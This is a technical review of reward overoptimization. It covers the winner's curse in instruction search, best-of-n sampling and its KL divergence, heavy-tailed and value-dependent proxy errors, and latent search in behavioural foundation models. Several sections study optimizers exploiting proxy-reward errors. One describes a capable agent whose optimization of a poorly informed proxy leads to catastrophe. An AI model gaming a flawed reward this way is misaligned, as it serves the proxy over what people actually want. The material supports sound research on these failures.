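Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect this quantity with the overstatement. They measure how strongly a choice depends on the errors in the scores by the mutual information I, which is the number of nats that the errors reveal about which candidate wins. If the errors have standard deviation σ and tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most

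σ · √(2I).

For a choice among N policies, I is at most ln N nats, so the overstatement is at most σ · √(2 ln N). The overstatement comes close to this limit in a large family of equally good policies with independent normal errors. If one policy is so much better that it would win whatever the errors, both I and the overstatement are close to zero. Picking at random among the top ten of 1,000 equally good policies, instead of taking the top one, lowers the limit from 3.7σ to 3.0σ.

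When a latent vector indexes the family, N is infinite, so ln N puts no limit on the winner's overstatement. Theorists replace ln N with the KL divergence between a distribution over policies, chosen in advance, and the distribution the search ends with. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that this works for uncountably many candidates. But the search must end with a spread of policies, because a single point in a continuous space has infinite KL divergence from any smooth starting distribution.

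### When some policies have few comparisons

The formula gives every policy the same error variance. But human comparisons are often spread unevenly across policies, and the policies with the fewest comparisons have the largest errors. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how serious this problem can be with only three options. Option X has a true reward of 1, while Y and Z have a true reward of 0. People compare X with Y 1,000 times but X with Z only once.

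Under the Bradley–Terry model, X beats Z with probability 0.73, so there is a 27% chance that Z wins their only comparison. If Z wins, the loss for that comparison keeps falling as Z's fitted lead over X grows, and no other comparison involves Z, so the best fit puts Z infinitely far ahead. The developer then deploys Z and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. The 1,000 comparisons between X and Y don't help, because they contain no information about Z.

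In the other 73% of cases, X wins and the fit puts Z infinitely far behind. That error is just as large but does no harm, since Z shouldn't win anyway. Selection exposes only overestimates, and options with few comparisons have the largest errors. Eleven comparisons between X and Z would cut the chance that Z comes out ahead from 27% to about 5%.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that the problem persists as the dataset grows if the extra comparisons go to the wrong pairs. Suppose each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving Z. However large n is, the probability of picking an option worth 0 is at least 9%. Z has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and it wins 27% of those single comparisons, so this case alone contributes about 10%.

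Tournaments that compare every pair of policies equally often, like the one for the Gran Turismo racing agents, avoid the imbalance. A neural preference model also behaves less extremely than this example, because it generalizes between similar behaviours and developers usually stop training it early. Zhu and colleagues show why stopping early helps. After one training step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. X would have about 460 more wins than losses and Z at most one more, so X would come first.

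They present uneven data as the root cause of overoptimization, which seems too strong. Their conclusion allows that bias in the preference data may also contribute, and collecting more comparisons of Z would not remove that bias.

### A test on language models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the formula on a process that repeats selection many times. A language model follows a written instruction. In each round it sees four of its mistakes, writes four new versions of the instruction, and tries each on a small set of test items. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The model behaves differently under each instruction, so every round is a selection from a family of five policies, the current one and the four new ones.

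These experiments score each instruction by its share of correct answers, without a preference model. On fresh items this score is right on average, so the experiments measure only sampling error, not the error a flawed preference model would add. A separate set of 600 items, never used for selection, gives a close estimate of each instruction's true accuracy.

The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. They ran the process eight times in each setting with 16, 64 or 256 selection items, reusing the same items in every round of a run. The table gives the final instruction's overstatement, which they call inflation, and its true gain over the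 starting instruction, both in percentage points.

| Model and task | Overstatement with 16 / 64 / 256 items | True gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Using sixteen times as many items cut the overstatement by a factor of 4 to 13. The formula gives a factor of 4 if noise dominates and 16 if true differences dominate. The results fall within that range, although the formula strictly covers only a single choice on fresh items. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose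 by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

#### How well the formula fits

Hu and Tang checked the formula more directly in runs where they also scored every candidate on the 600 held-out items. They picked each round's winner on one part of those items and measured its lead over the round's average on the rest. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The formula predicted the real fraction with an average error of 0.064 when it used normal distributions and 0.034 when it used the actual distribution of true effects.

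A harder test is to predict the overstatement in the ordinary runs, using estimates of s² and the average effect of a rewrite from separate pilot runs. The prediction must account for a second kind of selection, because the process keeps a rewrite only if it appears to beat the current instruction. This inflates the measured gain even when there is only one candidate. If a rewrite is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise but is accepted, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high.

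For rewrites accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average with 16 items, close to the predicted 9.0. The average excess was 3.2 points with 64 items (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 items (predicted 1.3). The predictions could be far off in single settings. With 16 items on Banking77, the excess was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though only four rewrites were accepted there. So the formula predicts the typical overstatement fairly well, but it isn't accurate enough to correct a particular winner's score to the nearest point.

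#### What reusing the items does

After the first round, the current instruction has already won on the same items, partly by luck, so a new rewrite has to beat that lucky score. In later rounds with 16 items, the measured gains of accepted rewrites were 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 in the fresh-item model. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in and say their data fit it but don't prove it.

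Errors add up over the rounds even when each step adds a smaller one. With 16 items, the current instruction's overstatement, measured relative to the starting instruction's own error, averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. Hu and Tang tried the natural remedy, drawing new items every round, in one setting. The process accepted twice as many rewrites, more of them harmful, and ended with a true gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, since it rests on three runs of each kind, but the result is plausible because most rewrites after the first round were harmful and fresh items gave them repeated chances to score well by chance.

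#### Hypotheses that failed

Only the hypothesis about overstatement largely held. Hu and Tang expected more selection items to produce better final instructions. They did for both models on TREC, with extra gains of 10.5 and 6.4 points, but not on GSM8K. Hu and Tang also expected runs with 16 items to lower accuracy on Banking77, since earlier exploratory runs had lost 5.4 points there. The new runs lost only 0.6 points on average, and half of them lost nothing. Two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better over whole runs than accepting any apparent improvement.

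A large overstatement therefore doesn't imply a poor choice. On TREC with 16 items, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score was 17.3 points too high, but its true accuracy still rose by 13.7 points. The gains were large because the starting instruction was a single sentence and easy to improve. When Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an already competent instruction, the reported gain on TREC with 16 items averaged 14.8 points, while true accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

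#### Fixed and growing pools

The closest match to a fixed policy family is their experiment with MIPROv2, a program that writes a pool of 16 instructions at the start and then searches among them. On TREC, selection with 16 items overstated the gain by 5.5 points and selection with 256 items by 0.7, while the formula predicted 9.0 and 0.9. Using 256 items also led to a better choice from almost the same pool, with a true gain of 11.4 points instead of 5.8. On Banking77, the instructions chosen with 16 items were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting instruction, although their scores implied a gain of 5.

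GEPA, another such program, keeps adding new instructions based on the ones that have scored well so far. With 16 items on TREC, its pool grew to 91 candidates, and it reported a gain of 45.0 points when the true gain was 18.5. The formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points for a pool of that size, but the actual overstatement was 26.5. Across all the GEPA runs with a large overstatement, the overstatement was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. When earlier scores on the same items decided which candidates got into the pool, counting the final candidates understates how much selection took place.

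## Best-of-n sampling: how true value rises and falls with n

In the formula for independent normal errors, the winner's true value rises with every candidate added. Testing this requires very large families, and few developers can afford to train thousands of policies. Generating thousands of responses to one prompt with a language model costs much less, so the best evidence about selection from very many candidates comes from best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses.

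### How far best-of-n moves the model

Each possible response has a rank u, the share of the model's own responses that score below it. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by this same factor. With n = 4, a median response becomes half as likely, and a response at the top becomes four times as likely.

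The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor over the winners. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so a useless preference model moves the language model exactly as far as a perfect one.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that each response is individually rare. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is only an upper bound. A model with few possible responses often draws the same one twice, and the repeat adds no new candidate. In their example with one good and one bad response, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is at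 most 2n(n − 1)δ too high. For long answers, δ is usually tiny because any exact wording is extremely unlikely.

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base distribution, ln n − (n − 1)/n, overstates the divergence when the list of policies is short. Suppose someone draws 100 times from a list of ten equally likely policies, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The formula gives 3.6 nats, but the true divergence is 2.3 (ln 10), because the best of the ten is almost certain to be drawn.

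The KL divergence also limits how much best-of-n can raise the average reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that this gain grows no faster than the square root of the divergence if the reward's tails under the original model are no thicker than a normal distribution's. For a reward between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the limit as R · √(KL/2). This is why researchers usually plot gains against √KL instead of n.

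### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement. Their gold model, the 6-billion-parameter preference model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They held out a tenth of these comparisons and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote responses to a broad range of instructions, and each proxy picked the response it scored highest for each instruction. They shifted all scores so that the unselected responses averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

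Writing d for √KL, they found that the gain in true value follows

R(d) = d · (α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast true value rises at the start, and β sets how fast the loss from overoptimization grows. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For fine-tuning, ln d replaces d inside the bracket.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true value peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and about 148 responses.

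| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Stopping at 16 responses gives up a tenth of the gain and saves nearly nine tenths of the computation. The gain also falls slowly past the peak, and doesn't return to zero until n reaches about 24 million.

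Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n up to 60,000. It predicted the new gold scores accurately, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so they could not predict how much the proxy score overstates the winner's true value.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing, but above that, more comparisons also helped. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

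Selection overfit the proxy about as much with a larger language model. When the team replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, responses started out better and gained less from selection. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

In one of their examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scores answers to a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10 the winner is a sponge, the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it is a tornado, which has a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it is a pothole, which has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

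The gold model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture the difference between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy's errors measured against another model may differ from its errors measured against people.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. A large pool of possible responses has independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, and chose the pairs without knowing the true values or the future prompts. The developer may also move at most K nats from a starting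 policy that ignores true value. The average gain over that starting policy is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives the two limits separately, beginning with the one from K. The starting policy picks without regard to value, so the true value of its choice is normally distributed. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can raise the average true value by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

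M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one that was never compared gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the data limit is 3.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 for 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 20%. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K passes 5.3 nats, or about 550 responses.

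Aouad and colleagues also give a method that, for large budgets, comes within a factor of √2 of the limit, even if the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise. The developer takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, or the best of a random subset if K is small.

They advise letting K grow like ln(pM). For best-of-n sampling, K is roughly ln n − 1, so n should grow as some power of M. The upper limit suggests raising n in proportion to M, but their construction supports raising it only in proportion to the square root of M. With 100 times as much data, the first rule gives 100 times as many responses per prompt, and the second gives 10 times as many.

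In the theory's limit, true value levels off at high K instead of falling. The proxy score in this construction is the best possible estimate of true value from the data. It is right on average even for the highest-scoring candidate, so searching harder for a high score never lowers the average true value. True value can fall only if the proxy has errors that optimal use of the data would have corrected.

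#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so larger training sets had more prompts. They evaluated the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score across the values of n they tried, and fitted curves to ten proxies in each setting.

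A curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted far worse, explaining 80.3% and 57.1% of the variance for the smallest proxy, so data had sharply diminishing returns.

The exact form is less certain, because ln M without the square root explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because √(ln M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6. The square root predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies. But when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (95.4% against 95.1%) and slightly worse for the middle one (95.7% against 96.3%).

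The true values in this experiment were not normally distributed. On all four prompts that the researchers checked, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side. The law still fit well, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on the normal assumption. However, the fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so the advice on how to set K rests mainly on the theory.

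### Why true value falls at all

Normally distributed errors that are independent of true value can't produce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, so the errors behind it must be non-normal or depend on true value.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an exact identity to narrow down the possibilities. Let Q(u) be the average true value of responses at rank u. Then the average true value of the winner is

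V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1. V can therefore fall only if Q decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. If Q rises to a single peak and then declines, V either does the same, only rises, or only falls.

With n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of responses. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until n approaches 1,000. So a rise in true value up to n = 100 is very weak evidence of what will happen at n = 10,000. For the same reason, a preference model can do well on ordinary test pairs and still fail on the responses selected at large n.

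#### Heavy-tailed errors

One cause of such a downturn is that huge errors are not rare enough. Suppose half of all responses are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and one of them gets a score of 10. Its error is 9 if it is worth 1 and 10 if it is worth 0. The table gives the odds that it is worth 1 under three kinds of error, all independent of true value.

| Error distribution | Odds at a score of 10 | Odds at a score of 100 |
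|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 to 1 | 10⁴³ to 1 |
| Laplace (density falls by a factor of 2.7 per point) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Power law (density proportional to 1/error⁴) | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

With normal errors, an extra point of error becomes less likely as the error grows, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good response. With Laplace errors, true value levels off when about 73% of the winners are good. With the power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a good response. A moderate n still picks more good responses than chance would, but at very large n the share of good winners falls back to 50%.

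Gui and colleagues proved this pattern for any bounded true value and tested it in simulations with n up to 512. They drew errors from Student's t-distributions, which are bell-shaped and have thicker tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, true value rose and then fell at every level of correlation between score and true value. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although their proof implies that it must eventually fall.

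*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. The Laplace plateau is an example of the weak law, and the power-law decline is an example of the strong law.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies true values that have no upper limit and errors that are independent of them. If the error has a sufficiently thicker tail than the true value, the average true value of responses scoring above a threshold approaches that of ordinary responses as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead thins out faster than any exponential, that average grows without limit.

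They also prove that under heavy tails a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a modest proxy score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that a score above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. Raising this probability to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 points to a policy's average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in a million adds as much, with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. A method that changes the probabilities directly might be able to do this, but best-of-n can't, since it would have to draw about a billion responses to find one score above 1,000.

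#### Errors that depend on true value

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the scores from real preference models have heavy tails. They looked at the scores two models gave to random text, and those one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model. The distributions mostly looked light-tailed. A dedicated search for extreme scores found none high enough to matter. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

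Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value can't produce the fall Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, but they also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

In one example, the proxy score is unbiased at every level of true value, and true values follow a standard normal distribution. For mediocre responses, those with a true value between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with standard deviation 2. For all others it is exact. About one response in a thousand is mediocre but scores above 6 by luck, while only one in a billion has a true value above 6, so nearly all the top-scoring responses are mediocre. Responses that score about 2 have an average true value of about 0.9, but those that score about 4 average only about 0.3. Even at the most extreme scores,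 the average never exceeds 1.

The same thing can happen when responses are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If the correct answers have the higher mean but the wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer typically catches up with the best correct one at around

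n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

In the table, correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Pairwise accuracy is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers' scores | Pairwise accuracy | n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.3 | 73% | 260 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |

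The formula is a rough approximation, especially when n is small, and n* is not exactly where accuracy peaks. But the table shows that pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how a preference model will perform under hard search. Among three models with almost the same pairwise accuracy, one can be safe to search with at any practical n while another goes wrong within ten responses.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for graded true values. If the proxy's error is normal but its spread depends on the true value, then as n grows without limit, the winner's true value approaches the one with the largest error spread. If that value is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking a response at random. In one simulation where this happened, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

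Dependence between the goal and the error is not enough on its own to make true value rise and then fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. Average true value is then linear in the proxy score, so it can't change direction. The paper calls the usual case benign because true value keeps growing, even though its correlation with the proxy weakens among the top scorers.

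Value-dependent error fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of their results, which is that hard search finds responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Answers can be bad in many ways that the training data didn't cover, and the proxy overrates some of these answers. But the measured curves don't show which features of the responses were responsible.

### How often the fall appears in practice

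Gui and colleagues looked for it in public data covering 13 preference models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was more accurate than average. The other six combinations all involved programming tasks.

Only one combination, which used Eurus-RM-7B, clearly improved and then declined. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others did worse than random selection from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these was Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. This would be expected if the problem lies in how a model's errors depend on whether the answer is correct.

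In a separate test, four preference models scored 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. With the question and answer shown in the usual format, none produced a statistically clear fall in accuracy as n grew. When the researchers showed only the answer, one model's accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 points by n = 256. The fall was no longer clear when they kept the usual chat format and masked the question, so the unfamiliar format was probably part of the cause.

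These results are more reassuring than the curves of Gao and colleagues, but they come from much weaker searches, with only 32 responses per prompt, and don't show what would happen at n = 1,000. Some of the newer preference models are also far larger than the proxies in the original study, and all of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The quality of an essay or a piece of advice is harder to define, and a preference model may make more systematic errors in judging it.

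### What carries over to selecting whole policies

The KL formula also applies if the candidate policies are independent draws from a larger population, such as policies given by randomly drawn latent vectors. The best of 1,000 is then at most 5.9 nats from that population. The limit for a fixed list, ln N, is one nat higher because it measures the distance from a random member of the list itself. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, selects again at every prompt, so with n = 16 its KL divergence can reach 184 nats over 100 prompts.

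Gui and colleagues' identity also holds for policies instead of responses, and they give a version for finite lists. A developer who has measured the true value of every policy in a trial family can use this version to calculate how well the top-scoring policy in any smaller random subset would do, without running another selection. The calculation is not reliable for larger families.

The coefficients α and β don't carry over, because they reflect errors on single responses. Averaging a policy's score over many prompts usually brings the random part of its error closer to a normal distribution, so heavy-tailed sampling errors are less of a danger. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors that depend on true value. Well-trained policies may behave much alike, while faulty ones can fail in many different ways, and a few of those may score very well. Such a family meets Yano and colleagues'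 condition for true value to rise and then fall as n grows.

In the bound of Aouad and colleagues, the limit from K applies to policies whenever their true values are normally distributed and the starting policy is chosen without regard to those values. The limit from M matters less. If people compare 50 policies directly, even a perfect ranking can't gain more than the best of 50 normal draws, about 2.2 standard deviations. More comparisons help the developer find the best policy but can't raise this limit.

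*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models the selection of whole policies. In the model, a highly capable agent knows which outcomes each policy leads to and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A random policy is useless but harmless, because causing great damage takes skill. Skillfully optimizing an arbitrary reward, however, usually has terrible results. So when the proxy is based on too little information about what people want, the policy that scores highest on it is worse than a random one.

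They calculate how much information a safe proxy needs. Suppose true reward can be as high as 1, an average below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and optimizing an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01 (including an allowance for its variance). Suppose also that even the easiest outcome to achieve is possible in only one environment in a million. The proxy must then contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons.

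That figure depends on the strong assumption that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement can still be enormous. They also prove that some limited amount of optimization can beat the best random policy even when the proxy contains very little information. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and search strength exist, but not how to find them.

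Their agent can choose any policy that raises the proxy reward, including ones no developer would have trained. Selection from a list of pretrained policies, by contrast, can't do worse than the worst policy on the list. A latent vector gives access to many more policies, and an optimizer can search them without listing them.

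## Latent search: optimizing the input that steers a frozen policy

Having 1,000 separate policies means training and storing 1,000 sets of weights, whereas a network steered by a latent vector z needs only one set for its whole family of policies. Latent search means looking for the z whose policy scores highest.

### How one network holds a family

Sikchi and colleagues search networks that researchers call behavioural foundation models. Pretraining uses recordings of an agent exploring its environment, with no rewards attached. It produces a feature map φ, which turns each state s into a list of d numbers, and a policy π_z for every vector z of the same length. Each z defines a reward, the weighted sum

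r_z(s) = φ(s)·z = φ₁(s)·z₁ + … + φ_d(s)·z_d,

and pretraining makes π_z approximately the best policy for that reward. For example, suppose a simulated walker has just two features, forward speed and torso height. With z = (1, 0) it should run as fast as it can, and with z = (1, −1) it should run fast while crouching. Learned features rarely have such clear meanings.

Behavioural foundation models predict features instead of rewards, which avoids having to train a separate policy for each of infinitely many rewards. Let ψ(s, a, z) be the expected discounted sum of the features the agent encounters if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π_z. Since the reward is a sum of features weighted by z, the expected future reward is ψ(s, a, z)·z. The policy picks the action that maximizes this value. Pretraining samples many values of z, and the network generalizes to the ones in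 between.

Doubling z doubles every reward but doesn't change which policy is best, so only the direction of z matters. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, use latent vectors with 50 components and rescale each to length √50, or about 7.1.

No such family can serve every reward. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) study a common design called forward-backward representations. They prove that an exact version needs at least as many features as there are state-action pairs, or 5,000 for an environment with 1,000 states and five actions. With fewer features, the predicted value of the best behaviour is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. They don't show how often such rewards come up in practice.

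### Using a preference model's score as the reward

For a new task, the developer needs the z whose reward φ(s)·z comes closest to the reward r(s) that the task calls for. The standard method is linear regression on recorded states:

z_r = argmin over z of E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²] = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ · E[φ(s)r(s)].

This requires no interaction with the environment and no further training. A preference model can supply r(s) if it scores individual states or very short clips. If it only scores whole episodes, the regression has no state rewards to fit, and the developer needs a method that compares episodes.

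The regression discards any part of the score that isn't a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the walker's preference score is 2 · speed + height − 3 · scraping, where scraping measures how much the feet drag. All three quantities have mean 0 and variance 1 in the recordings, and φ contains only speed and height, which are uncorrelated. If scraping is uncorrelated with both features, the regression gives z = (2, 1), and the resulting policy runs fast however much its feet drag. If scraping has a correlation of 0.5 with speed and none with height, the regression lowers the weight on speed by 1.5, giving z = (0.5, 1). The walker then mostly stands tall, although running without scraping would score higher.

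The regression may discard an error in the preference model, in which case the projection helps, or it may discard something people care about, and the calculation gives no way to tell which. In the extreme case that Sikchi and colleagues describe, the reward is unrelated to every feature, and the regression returns z = 0, which carries no information about the task. The result also depends on the recordings. If they contain few of the states people like, those states have little influence on z.

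### Improving on the first guess

The policy that regression selects is often not the best in the family, so Sikchi and colleagues give two methods that start from z_r and improve it through interaction with the environment.

Residual Latent Adaptation, or ReLA, splits the value of a policy into two parts:

Q_r(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)·z_r + Q_leftover(s, a).

The first part is the value under the reward that the regression recovered, and the pretrained network already predicts it. The second is the value under the leftover reward, r(s) − φ(s)·z_r. ReLA trains a small network on the agent's experience to predict the second part. It then computes how a slight change in z would change the policy's actions, and therefore the total value, and moves z in the direction that raises that value. The agent collects more experience with the new z, and the cycle repeats.

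If r is a preference model's score, the small network restores everything the regression discarded, including the preference model's errors. ReLA can therefore find policies that score higher than the first guess, but it can also exploit those errors.

Lookahead Latent Adaptation, or LoLA, needs no second network. It keeps a normal distribution over latents, centred at first on z_r, and repeats four steps:

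1. Draw k latents from the distribution.
2. Run each latent's policy for n steps from the same starting state, and add up the rewards. The pretrained network estimates the value of whatever comes after step n.
3. Subtract from each total the average of the other k − 1 totals.
4. Move the centre towards latents with positive results and away from those with negative ones.

Suppose three latents earn 10, 6 and 5. The first beats the average of the other two by 4.5, while the second and third fall short by 1.5 and 3, so the centre moves mostly towards the first. Subtracting this "leave-one-out" average makes the update less noisy, because a lucky starting state raises all three totals and the shared gain cancels out. In practice n was 100 or 250 steps. With a discount of 0.98 per step, the pretrained network's estimate counts for only 13% of its full value at 100 steps and 0.6% at 250, so LoLA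 relies mainly on observed rewards.

On 64 simulated tasks, the two methods improved on the regression's policies by about 10 to 40%. LoLA gained roughly 40% on a humanoid within 20 episodes. It improved almost steadily, whereas ReLA moved z much further from its starting value and lost performance early in one environment. But LoLA has to reset the simulation to arbitrary earlier states, which is impossible with a real robot. Both methods also had access to the true reward in these tests, so the gains show how much better the best latents are, but not how well a search guided by a flawed score would find them.

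### Tuning the latent from comparisons

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, adjust the latent directly from comparisons, without a separate preference model. Their main experiments use two pretrained Minecraft agents. An encoder turns a prompt into a goal vector g, which plays the part of z, and the policy π(a | s, g) chooses actions that suit the goal. The developer runs roughly 100 episodes with this first goal, marks some as preferred and others as rejected, and pairs them up. The search then changes g to minimize the average over pairs of

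−ln σ(β · (A_preferred − A_rejected)), where A = Σ ln(π(a | s, g) / π(a | s, g_ref)).

Here σ is the logistic function, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and g_ref is the goal that generated the episodes. A measures how much more likely the new goal makes the actions in an episode, and β sets how strongly the comparisons count. This is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on comparisons, and it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with β · A in place of the score. At the start, g equals g_ref, so both sums are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β = 1 and a new goal makes the preferred episode twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

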